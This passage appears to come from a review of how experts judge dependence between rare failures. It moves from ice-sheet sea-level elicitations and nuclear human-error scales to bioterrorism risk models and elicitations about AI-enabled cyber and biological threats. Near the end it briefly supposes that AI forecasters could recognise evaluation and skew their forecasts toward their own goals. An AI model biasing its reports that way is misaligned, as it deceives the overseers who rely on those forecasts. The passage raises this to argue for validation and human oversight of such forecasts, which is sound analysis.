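Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked about quantities, and specifically about their extremes, whereas the climate panel gave factors for events that either happen or don't. Twenty-two ice specialists attended two-day workshops in 2018, 13 in Washington and 9 near London. They judged three processes (snow accumulation, the flow of ice into the sea, and meltwater runoff) for each of three ice sheets (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica).

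Nine quantities make 36 pairs, which was too many to ask the experts about. The team kept 10, added three links between ice sheets, and assumed conditional independence elsewhere. The experts answered the conditional-exceedance question twice for each remaining pair, once for the medians and once for the 95th percentiles.

Nuclear studies in the 1990s had used only the median question. The team concluded from a pilot with an earlier panel that tail dependence could be significant and that a Gaussian copula would be wrong.

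Experts could describe dependence in words. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) gives a scale for converting their answers to conditional probabilities. "Positive" means 0.7 at the median and 0.5 in the tail, and "weak positive" means 0.6 and 0.3. The tail probability under independence is 0.05, so even an answer of "weak positive" makes the second extreme six times as likely as it would be under independence.

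The table shows how much dependence changed the 95th percentile of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level. The middle row comes from the 2024 reanalysis.

| | Independent | With dependence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 3 °C of warming, by 2100 | 72 cm | 79 cm | 9% |
| 5 °C of warming, by 2100 | 148 cm | 165 cm | 11% |
| 5 °C of warming, by 2300 | 823 cm | 966 cm | 17% |

Bamber and colleagues summarize the effect of dependence as roughly 15%. The weighting of experts had a larger effect. For 5 °C of warming by 2100, switching from equal weights to performance weights moved the 95th percentile by 24 cm, while accounting for dependence moved it by 17 cm. In the pilot, the shifts were 40 cm and 7 cm.

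Dependence mattered more further out in the tail. Kurowicka and colleagues report that it raised the chance of more than two meters by 2100 from 0.01 to 0.048. The 0.048 is hard to reconcile with their other figures, since they put 5% of the distribution above 1.65 meters and 1% above about 2.6 meters. A smooth curve through those two points gives about 0.03 at two meters, which would mean that dependence tripled the chance instead of nearly quintupling it.

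Dependence can make a large difference to AI threats, despite the 15% figure for sea level. Sea level is a sum, and one large contribution can push a sum into its tail even if the others are not large. The worked example concerns two things going wrong at once. If two quantities each have a 5% chance of being extreme, the chance that both are is 0.0025 under independence and 0.035 under a tail answer of 0.7, which is 14 times as high.

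The sum of several uncertain quantities becomes more sensitive to correlation as the number of quantities grows. If n equally uncertain quantities all have correlation ρ with one another, the standard deviation of their total is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. In the example from the experts' briefing note, with 500 quantities and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is about 10. For ten AI threats with the same correlation, it would be about 1.7.

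### Weak points in the ice-sheet elicitation

Some experts' own answers were inconsistent with each other. One said that extreme ice flow and extreme snowfall in Greenland would coincide with probability 0.7, but after the analysts had fitted that expert's other answers, the closest they could get for this pair was 0.24. Another saw no overall link between runoff and snowfall but a strong one in the tail, and strong links between each of them and ice flow. In the fitted model, that expert's 0.7 for runoff and ice flow became 0.47. The vine structure could not prevent these inconsistencies, because the experts judged each pair without conditioning on other variables and the analysts had to work out the conditional copulas afterward.

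The weights are also open to question. All 16 seed questions were about single quantities, but the analysts applied the resulting weights to the dependence answers too. The earlier field studies found little sign that experts who judge single quantities well also judge dependence well. Eight experts received weight, and two of them had 58% of it. For 5 °C of warming, one of those two gave a mean estimate of 79 cm for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100, and the other gave 43 cm.

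The experts judged dependence only for 5 °C of warming in 2100, and the team applied those judgments to every other date and to the 2 °C scenario. That is a strong assumption for 2300, when the effect looks largest.

Critics had already disputed how to interpret such answers. After de Vries and van de Wal proposed a different way to combine the judgments from an earlier ice-sheet study, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended their method in a published commentary. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* (2017) found that Antarctic projections depended considerably on how analysts turned expert answers into full distributions, especially in the tails.

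In the study's favor, the American and European panels worked separately and arrived at broadly similar totals. Experts also wrote down the processes behind their numbers, so a glaciologist who doubts an answer can dispute the reasoning.

### Turning words into failure probabilities at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers adopted a cruder method much earlier and still use it. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, whose formula appeared above among the verbal scales. Analysts typically ask how likely a control room operator who has set one valve wrongly is to set the next one wrongly, or how likely a colleague is to miss the mistake. The analyst considers whether the same person does both tasks, how close the tasks are in time and place, how alike they are,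 and how much stress the people are under, then chooses one of five levels of dependence.

The formula is easier to understand in another form:

P(B given A) = w + (1 − w) × P(B)

With probability w, the first failure makes the second certain; otherwise the second has its usual probability. The weight w is 0 for zero dependence, 0.05 for low, 0.143 for medium, 0.5 for high and 1 for complete. The weights in the handbook are judgments, not counts of how often one error followed another.

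The formula needs one event to come first. In a control room, the procedure determines the order. For a bad cyber failure and a bad biological one there is no natural order, and the choice changes the answer:

| Level | P(B given A) | Joint probability | P(A given B) | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Low | 0.0975 | 0.0098 | 0.145 | 0.0073 |
| Medium | 0.186 | 0.0186 | 0.229 | 0.0114 |
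| High | 0.525 | impossible | 0.55 | 0.0275 |
| Complete | 1 | impossible | 1 | 0.05 |

"Medium" dependence gives a joint probability of 0.0186 if the analyst starts from A and 0.0114 if the analyst starts from B. "High" and "complete" dependence give impossible joint probabilities if the analyst starts from A, but valid ones from B. Impossible results arise only when the second event is rarer than the first, so starting from the rarer event avoids them.

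The scale fails for very rare events. Suppose B had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05. With A at 0.10, P(B given A) could be at most 0.01, but "low" dependence would give 0.051. The lowest level of dependence above zero always gives a conditional probability of at least 0.05, which is reasonable for a tired operator at a row of valves but far too high for a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

The scale has lasted because it corrects a worse error, that of treating failures as independent. Suppose three safeguards each fail with probability 0.05. If they are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.05³ = 0.000125. If each failure has medium dependence on the one before, the probability is 0.05 × 0.186 × 0.186 = 0.0017, nearly 14 times as high. A later method, SPAR-H (2005), kept the formula but replaced the free judgment with a checklist covering whether the crew and place were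 the same, whether the actions were close in time, and whether there were new cues. A reviewer can check whether the crew was the same much more easily than whether w should be 0.143.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to good practice, from the same year, suggests that analysts set a minimum of about one in 100,000 for the combined probability of several human errors in one accident, even when the product of their individual probabilities is smaller, because something nobody modeled could still cause them all. An AI risk analyst could set a similar minimum for the joint probability of several defense failures. The analyst would again have to use judgment to choose the number, but the choice would be visible to readers.

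### Bioterrorism and attackers who adapt

The US Department of Homeland Security's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006, had to estimate the behavior of terrorists, who, unlike valves and glaciers, can change what they do in response to an estimate. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk using an event tree, a diagram of the steps in an attack, such as choosing an agent, obtaining it, producing it and releasing it. Experts gave a probability for each branch, conditional on the branches before it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results.

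For event B, a very short tree might have three steps. A capable group tries an attack within the five years (0.25), it obtains and produces an agent (0.5), and the defenses fail badly (0.4). The product of these probabilities is 0.05.

A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It recommended that the department stop using the assessment for decisions until it had fixed the method's flaws. The committee found the probability model needlessly complicated. More fundamentally, it objected that the tree treated terrorists' choices as chance events, when terrorists are intelligent opponents who respond to what the defender does.

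Brown and Cox developed the objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). It applies even to well-calibrated experts, because their probabilities are conditional on what the defender knows, while attackers act on their own information and can do research before committing to an attack.

The short tree shows how this works. Suppose the experts are right that 40% of possible plans would defeat the defenses. The attackers can test a plan, and the test gives the right verdict 80% of the time. They keep looking until a plan passes. The share of passing plans that really work is

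(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

so the probability of B is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.09, nearly double the tree's 0.05. Every number the experts gave was correct as an average over plans. The attackers did not pick an average plan.

Fixed probabilities can also overstate the value of a defense. Suppose a group is choosing between a cyberattack, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and does 1 unit of harm, and a biological attack, which succeeds with probability 0.2 and does 2.5 units. It prefers the cyberattack because its expected harm is higher, at 0.6 against 0.5. If the defender halves the chance that a cyberattack succeeds, the group switches to the biological attack, and the expected harm falls only to 0.5. A tree that keeps the attacker's choice fixed would put it at 0.3.

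The tree can also overstate the harm. If the defender then halves the success of biological attacks too, the two options are worth 0.3 and 0.25 to the group. If the group attacks only when an option is worth more than 0.35, it gives up, but the tree still shows a harm of 0.3.

### Replies to the adaptive-adversary objection

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues answered the committee's earlier criticism in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), arguing that terrorism risk analysis was too new for any single method to suffice and that event trees still had a place beside models of the attackers' decisions. Event trees remain a good way to list what an attack requires, and several of the steps, such as whether a culture grows or a vaccine works, are matters of chance.

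Game-theoretic and related models calculate the attacker's choice, so experts don't have to estimate it. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, described a defender–attacker–defender model in which the defender invests first, the attacker sees the defenses and picks the most damaging option, and the defender responds to the attack. The model then calculates the probability of each attack. Their bioterrorism example used invented data, so it demonstrates the method without testing it.

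This solves the problem of fixed probabilities but needs other inputs that are just as hard to get. Someone has to say what the attackers want, what they can do and what they believe about the defenses. In the example above, suppose there is an even chance that the group has no biological skills. After the cyber defenses improve, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. The experts still have to give probabilities, but now about the attackers' abilities, which may be easier to judge than their next move and should at least change less when the defenses change.

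Brown and Cox recommended robust decision analysis, which means looking for defenses that do tolerably well across the whole range of probabilities that attackers might be acting on. A defender who follows this advice needs only a range of probabilities from the experts.

The objection implies that P(B given A) depends on how many attackers there are and whether they have to choose between attacks, which the usual question omits. A jump in AI ability makes both attacks easier and so links A and B positively. But if there is only one capable group and it can mount only one attack, the joint probability of A and B is zero. With many independent groups, the positive link from AI ability outweighs this constraint.

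### Theory, partial data and hazards that react

Physical theory helped experts agree when one mechanism dominated. Fresh water from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, and models and ancient climate records both support this. For West Antarctic meltwater, Wunderling and colleagues describe two mechanisms that tend to strengthen the circulation and one that tends to weaken it, and the experts could not agree on a direction. Cyber and biological failures look more like the West Antarctic case. A shared jump in AI ability raises the dependence between them, attackers having to choose between the two lowers it, and government reactions could do either. This is a reason to judge the causes one at a time, as Arbenz and Canestraro's actuaries did.

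In some cases, experts had data on parts of the problem, but never on the dependence itself. Ice specialists could show how well they judged single measurements from their field. Nuclear analysts based their ratings on facts that others can look up, such as who did the task and when. An AI panel could similarly ask whether two safeguards come from the same supplier, rely on the same test or are managed by the same team. Anyone with access could check the answers, though turning them into a probability would still take judgment.

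The third difference is whether the hazard reacts, and the worked example includes both kinds. A flawed test that both fields use resembles the valve errors, because the flaw does not depend on anyone's estimate of it. An expert can reasonably give a conditional probability for it. Brown and Cox's argument applies to whether attackers exploit the flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw exists, and that an attacker who chose plans at random would use it one time in five. The flaw then adds 0.02 to the chance that a given attack gets through. If attackers can search for the flaw and always find it, it adds the full 0.10, which is five times as much, even though the experts' 10% is right in both cases.

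## Elicitations about AI threats and safeguards

SaferAI and the Forecasting Research Institute have run some of the most detailed elicitations on AI risk. Experts have judged the steps of a single attack, the effect of AI ability on a single risk, and what safeguards would achieve if they were in place. None of the studies discussed here asked how likely a bad biological failure is given a bad cyber one, P(B given A), or how likely one safeguard is to fail once another has failed. Some of the experts' answers still imply a degree of dependence, which an analyst can work out. Researchers have checked one set of forecasts against a laboratory trial.

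### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses SaferAI's general method to model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model estimates the expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

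The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team followed the IDEA protocol for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The model of that scenario has ten factors, and the experts judged each factor at five levels of AI ability. Each judgment took four numbers, so each expert gave as many as 200 numbers in each of two rounds. The team skipped any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time. For the other eight scenarios, language models made the estimates instead of experts, and one human expert reviewed them.

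Dependence matters most for the probability of success, because an attacker must complete several steps, such as breaking in, moving through the network and encrypting files. The experts estimated each step's probability, assuming that the previous step had succeeded and that the attacker's AI could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

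This is much better than multiplying marginal probabilities. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the rest succeed with probability 0.1.

| What the analyst multiplies | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Each step's marginal probability (0.5) | 0.001 |
| Each step's probability given the previous step (0.82) | 0.08 |
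| Each step's probability given all the earlier steps | 0.17 |

Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether. They are right if the expert pictures an attacker who has got through every earlier step. In this example, an expert who thinks only about the previous step would give an estimate half the true figure.

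Some steps have alternative routes, and the attacker needs only one of them to work. The models treat these routes as independent, so if two ways into a network each work with probability 0.3, the attacker gets in with probability 0.51. But if both rely on the same careless administrator, they may work or fail together, and the probability is closer to 0.3. When successes tend to occur together like this, assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances if there are alternative routes and understates them if every step is necessary.

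The models handle another kind of dependence well. An expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others, so each simulation run takes all its numbers from a single expert. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a probability of 0.2 and another gives each 0.8. Multiplying each expert's answers and then averaging gives a 0.34 probability that both steps occur, whereas averaging the experts first and then multiplying gives 0.25.

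The AI's benchmark score affects nearly every factor. Each published result fixes the score at one of two levels, that of the best AI of October 2025 or that of an AI that solves every problem in the tests. Because the score is known within each result, it creates no dependence between the factors, just as D creates none between A and B once an expert knows whether D has happened. The network can also take a probability distribution over scores, which would make the factors rise and fall together.

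### What the cyber models leave out

Murray and colleagues don't model how defenders react because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, but they say future work should include the defenders' response. Their models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined users can still get around the safeguards of leading models. Adding safeguards would mean multiplying the risk by the probability that attackers get that access. That access would be another common driver, since a single way around one company's safeguards could raise the risk in all nine scenarios at once.

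The method also omits entirely new kinds of attack. It starts from a baseline without AI and estimates how much AI changes it, which doesn't work when the baseline is zero.

The nine models also run separately. One covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them, and some buyers use the passwords for ransomware, which has its own models. Murray and colleagues suggest chaining such models together in future. Omitting these links matters little for expected losses, because the expected total is the sum of the nine expected losses however the losses depend on each other, apart from any double counting. But the sum doesn't measure how likely several bad outcomes are in the same year.

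Some of the nine experts made strange mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that AI greatly hinders the attacker, and seems to have ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as a cautious outlier should. The rank correlation between distance from the group and width of the range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8. The correlation doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

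They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the numbers are also out of date. The two tests are Cybench, with 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. The leading model solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024 and 55% by October 2025, when the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%. Much stronger models have come out since, so the results for an AI that solves every problem are probably a better guide to late 2026 than the results labeled "state of the art". Once models solve every problem, the test no longer measures differences between them, and the estimated risk stops rising even if the real risk keeps rising.

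### How common the independence assumption is

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They report that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent and rarely justify the assumption. They doubt it because AI abilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at helping the code avoid detection.

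They also explain why modelers accept this. Ten parameters have 45 pairs, and adding 45 poorly known numbers can introduce so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose. This is a good argument against eliciting all 45 numbers, but a weaker one against using a common driver, which needs only ten.

The same assumption appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use. Murray and colleagues, in SaferAI's general method paper, note that some attempts to quantify safety cases combine the arguments as if they were independent. The size of the resulting error depends on how the arguments fit together. If a case rests on ten claims that must all be true, each with probability 0.99, independence gives an overall probability of 0.904, and the lowest possible figure under any dependence is 0.90. The assumption is therefore almost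 harmless for a list of necessary claims. For layers of defense, where any one safeguard is enough to prevent harm, it can understate the risk many times over, as it did for the three safeguards in the nuclear example.

Touzet and colleagues would like regulators to require developers to build scenario models that account for dependence, have independent experts audit them, and compare the results with limits set in advance. They list copulas and Bayesian networks among the suitable tools.

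In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley propose using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. They also review the thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks. Most describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, but Meta's describe outcomes. The companies set thresholds separately for each field, so a model just below every threshold could still raise several risks at once. xAI had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not yet for cyber risks.

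The Berkeley network includes defenses as nodes, so a user can change a defense and see how the risk changes. The case study is about phishing, but the worked example shows how this could apply to two threats. In that example, D is the event that highly capable AI without working safeguards is widely available, and its probability is 0.2. D can be split into two nodes: capable AI becomes widely available (0.5), and its safeguards then fail (0.4). If better safeguards halve the 0.4, the probability of D falls to 0.1.

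| | Safeguards fail with probability 0.4 | Safeguards fail with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| P(B) | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| P(A and B) | 0.016 | 0.008 |

The chance of a double failure falls by about half, while each single failure becomes only 37.5% less likely. A model that treated A and B separately would miss this extra benefit. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that their network has the usual weaknesses of the method.

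### Biological risk, given AI ability and given safeguards

In July 2025 the institute published the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions. The experts' medians were:

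| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The two safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement for synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers to the questions about AI ability.

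These are the kind of conditional probabilities a Bayesian network needs. If AI matches the virologists, the risk rises fivefold. In the worked example, D raises the probability of B fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.20, so the made-up increase is at least of a size that experts might give.

Each expert's answers also have to be consistent with each other. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists can give a match by then at most a 20% chance, because a higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.3%. The experts seem to have stayed within this limit, since most did not expect a match until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team in April 2025. According to the panel's answers, the risk should then have been about 1.5%.

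Later estimates did not rise to that level. Some months after the match, the institute asked another 77 people about a similar outbreak, and the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels were different and the definitions of the outbreak differed slightly. But it suggests that people may exaggerate the importance of a condition when a question draws attention to it, or may not notice when the condition comes true. In either case, an analyst shouldn't put a conditional forecast into a network without asking the experts again once the condition holds.

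The safeguard answers are the most relevant to defense failures, but they don't show whether the two safeguards would fail together. With both in place, about a third of the risk remains (0.4/1.25 = 0.32). Estimating dependence also requires knowing how much risk would remain with each safeguard alone. If each alone would leave 57% of the risk, the two work independently, because 0.57 × 0.57 is about 0.32. If each alone would leave only 32%, the second adds nothing, because it stops only attacks that the first one stops. The two cases call for different policies, although the medians in the table would be the same.

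The condition is also only that the safeguards are in place, not that they work. A user who got around an AI company's restrictions might also learn from the AI how to get past the DNA seller's checks. Experts who assumed the safeguards mostly work would have had little reason to consider this.

### Forecasts compared with a laboratory trial

Researchers can rarely check forecasts like these, but they have measured whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, which is one step between AI ability and an epidemic.

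Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading language models, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

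Before the results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column is the ratio of the two medians.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
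|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Measured in the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters expected far more beginners to succeed than did. The median forecast was 27%, or about 21 of the 77 people with language models, but only four succeeded. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, although the virologists knew the work best. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

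For dependence, though, the ratio matters more than the levels, because it shows how much the condition changes the probability. The trial is much less decisive about the ratio, because only nine people completed all three tasks, four with language models and five without. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, a range that includes every ratio in the table. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of about 1.3 for the three core tasks, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists were the worst on the levels, but their ratio matches that estimate almost exactly. This may be luck, and a ratio of two medians is only a rough summary of what a group believes. But it shows that an expert can be badly wrong about both probabilities and still be about right on how they are related. The field studies of rivers and rainfall also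 suggested that someone can be poor at estimating single quantities but good at estimating dependence.

The trial found some signs that language models helped people make partial progress. People with the models got further at 21 of 22 measured steps, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of people without them. The models were poor at choosing DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. These results apply to models from mid-2025. Forecasters who had seen the results still expected 11% of beginners with language models to succeed in 2030.

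Parry and colleagues also asked how the trial changed people's estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success only roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

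With a success rate of 50%, the median forecast was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave if half of non-experts could make influenza. This agreement is reassuring about the wording of the questions, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because both groups started from the same 0.3% and neither has seen the outcome. The answers were also much closer together in the second survey than in the first, which could be because the participants had seen the trial results or because they had seen each other's forecasts.

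### One driver behind several risks

To study dependence between threats, an analyst can look for studies in which the same people judged several risks under the same scenarios. Several groups have asked conditional questions about AI in general. METR (2025), an organization that tests AI systems, surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about the effects of automating AI research, given various test results. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, worked with the Future of Life Institute to combine forecasts with four possible states of the world in 2030. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the Forecasting Research Institute's tree method on AI risk.

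The most useful numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey of May and June 2026. AI experts judged several risks in a world of slow AI progress and in a world of rapid progress. In the rapid world, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' median forecasts were:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
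|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

The pace of progress is a common driver here, and these ratios limit how much dependence it can create. Suppose rapid progress makes A and B each r times as likely as slow progress does, and the pace of progress is their only link. The joint probability is then at most (1 + r)²/(4r) times its value under independence. The joint probability reaches this limit when rapid progress has probability 1/(1 + r). Adding scenarios between slow and rapid can only lower the limit. In the worked example, where P(B given A) is 0.05 under independence, the limits are:

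| Effect of rapid progress on A | Effect of rapid progress on B | Highest possible P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 times | 0.06 |
| 5 times | 5 times | 0.09 |
| 12.5 times | 12.5 times | 0.18 |

Even with the strongest effect in the survey, P(B given A) stays below the 0.20 of the intermediate case. An expert who says 0.20 or more would have to assume a stronger driver than the pace of progress, a second shared cause, or a direct effect of one failure on the other. The network's 0.16 relied on D making each failure 16 times as likely.

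The ratios in this calculation are for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is much worse than a bad cyber or biological failure, and for ordinary cybercrime losses, which are much milder. The true ratios for A and B could therefore be higher or lower. The limit also assumes that "slow" and "rapid" cover every possibility, so it would be too low if progress could be faster than the rapid scenario. An analyst could instead ask a panel directly for the probabilities of A and B under slow and under rapid progress.

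The written reasons in the same survey describe both positive and negative dependence. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, which would weaken defenses in every field at once. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe. This negative link between early and later failures could offset part of the positive dependence that rapid progress creates. The survey's published forecasts don't include an estimate of this offset.

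### Language models as stand-in experts

Language models could ease the shortage of suitable experts, and they don't tire. A model can answer all 90 conditional questions about ten threats in minutes, but it is hard to know whether the answers are good.

Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and compared its answers with those of the nine humans on the one scenario both had judged. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did and gave narrower ranges. The humans became less certain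 as they considered more capable AI, which is reasonable, but the model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because the experts and the language models saw the same baseline figures and probabilities cannot go above 1. The match also concerns the steps of one attack. Neither group estimated the dependence between two attacks, so the comparison can't show whether language models would agree with experts about P(B given A).

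Some of the model's answers contradicted each other. The instructions described an AI that could solve every problem up to and including a given one, so an AI that solves a harder problem must help an attacker at least as much. Yet for some factors the simulated experts gave a lower figure for the harder problem. They may have judged how relevant each problem was to the attack and forgotten the rest of the description. For two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, their estimates implied that the AI of October 2025 made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that clumsy AI tools get in the way of skilled attackers, and partly to the model replacing wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower ones, an artifact of the method that lowered the average.

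The most ambitious use of language models for such forecasts so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Every week, several leading models search the web and give probabilities for AI catastrophes, epidemics, cyber incidents and other harms. According to the institute's launch announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the first four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. Human experts had given 0.3% and 2% on similar questions.

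The dashboard also has conditional forecasts, in which each model predicts the best AI's score on a general index of ability six months later, then forecasts risk for higher and lower scores. If the score was at the 75th percentile of the model's own prediction, its forecast risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 (the median of the four models).

This allows a test of coherence, because the unconditional forecast must equal the average of the conditional ones. If the forecast never falls as the score rises, it must be at least 1.42 times the unconditional forecast in the top quarter of outcomes, so it can average at most 0.86 times the unconditional forecast in the other three quarters. If a model raised its forecast by 42% for good scores but barely lowered it for poor ones, its forecasts would be incoherent. The published medians pass a simpler test, because at every date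 the median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI is lower than that of a catastrophe from any cause.

Since the dashboard covers both cyber and biological harm, its makers could also test the models with the inverse-probability check on A and B. The models would have to answer the two questions in separate sessions. Otherwise, a model could calculate the second answer from the first, and passing would show only that it can do the arithmetic. The launch announcement and project page describe conditions involving AI ability and policy, but none involving another threat.

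### Errors that the models share

The institute's main argument for trusting such forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, in July 2026. This is strong evidence of general forecasting skill, but a benchmark can only use questions whose answers eventually become known. It therefore has the same weakness as seed questions for human experts, and it doesn't test judgments of dependence between rare disasters.

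Averaging several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If five simulated experts have errors of the same size, averaging makes the typical error 55% smaller when the errors are independent, but only 8% smaller when they have a correlation of 0.8. Murray and colleagues found that a second round, in which the simulated experts could revise their estimates, did not significantly improve them. One would expect this if all five simulated experts already knew the same things, because much of the benefit of a human Delphi comes from learning what others know.

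The dashboard's four models differ more than five personas of one model do. Their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. But they come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all learned from much of the same public writing on AI risk. If that writing encourages an illusory correlation between cyber and biological threats, all four models may repeat it, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Human experts have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they read the same literature.

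Jackson and colleagues point out that language models, unlike human experts, are estimating the danger of systems like themselves. As models become more capable, they may recognize when someone is evaluating them, and a model with goals of its own might have a reason to bias its forecasts. The workshop paper calls for more validation and for humans to oversee the estimates, but it does not conclude that analysts should exclude language models, given how scarce human experts are.

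When the forecasts serve as a safeguard, this becomes a question of defense failure. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government or outside agency build forecasting models on top of the leading AI models and let them read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. These models would forecast, for example, the probability of a biological disaster within a year if a company releases a new model. Regulators would act on a high forecast instead of waiting for testers to discover the danger.

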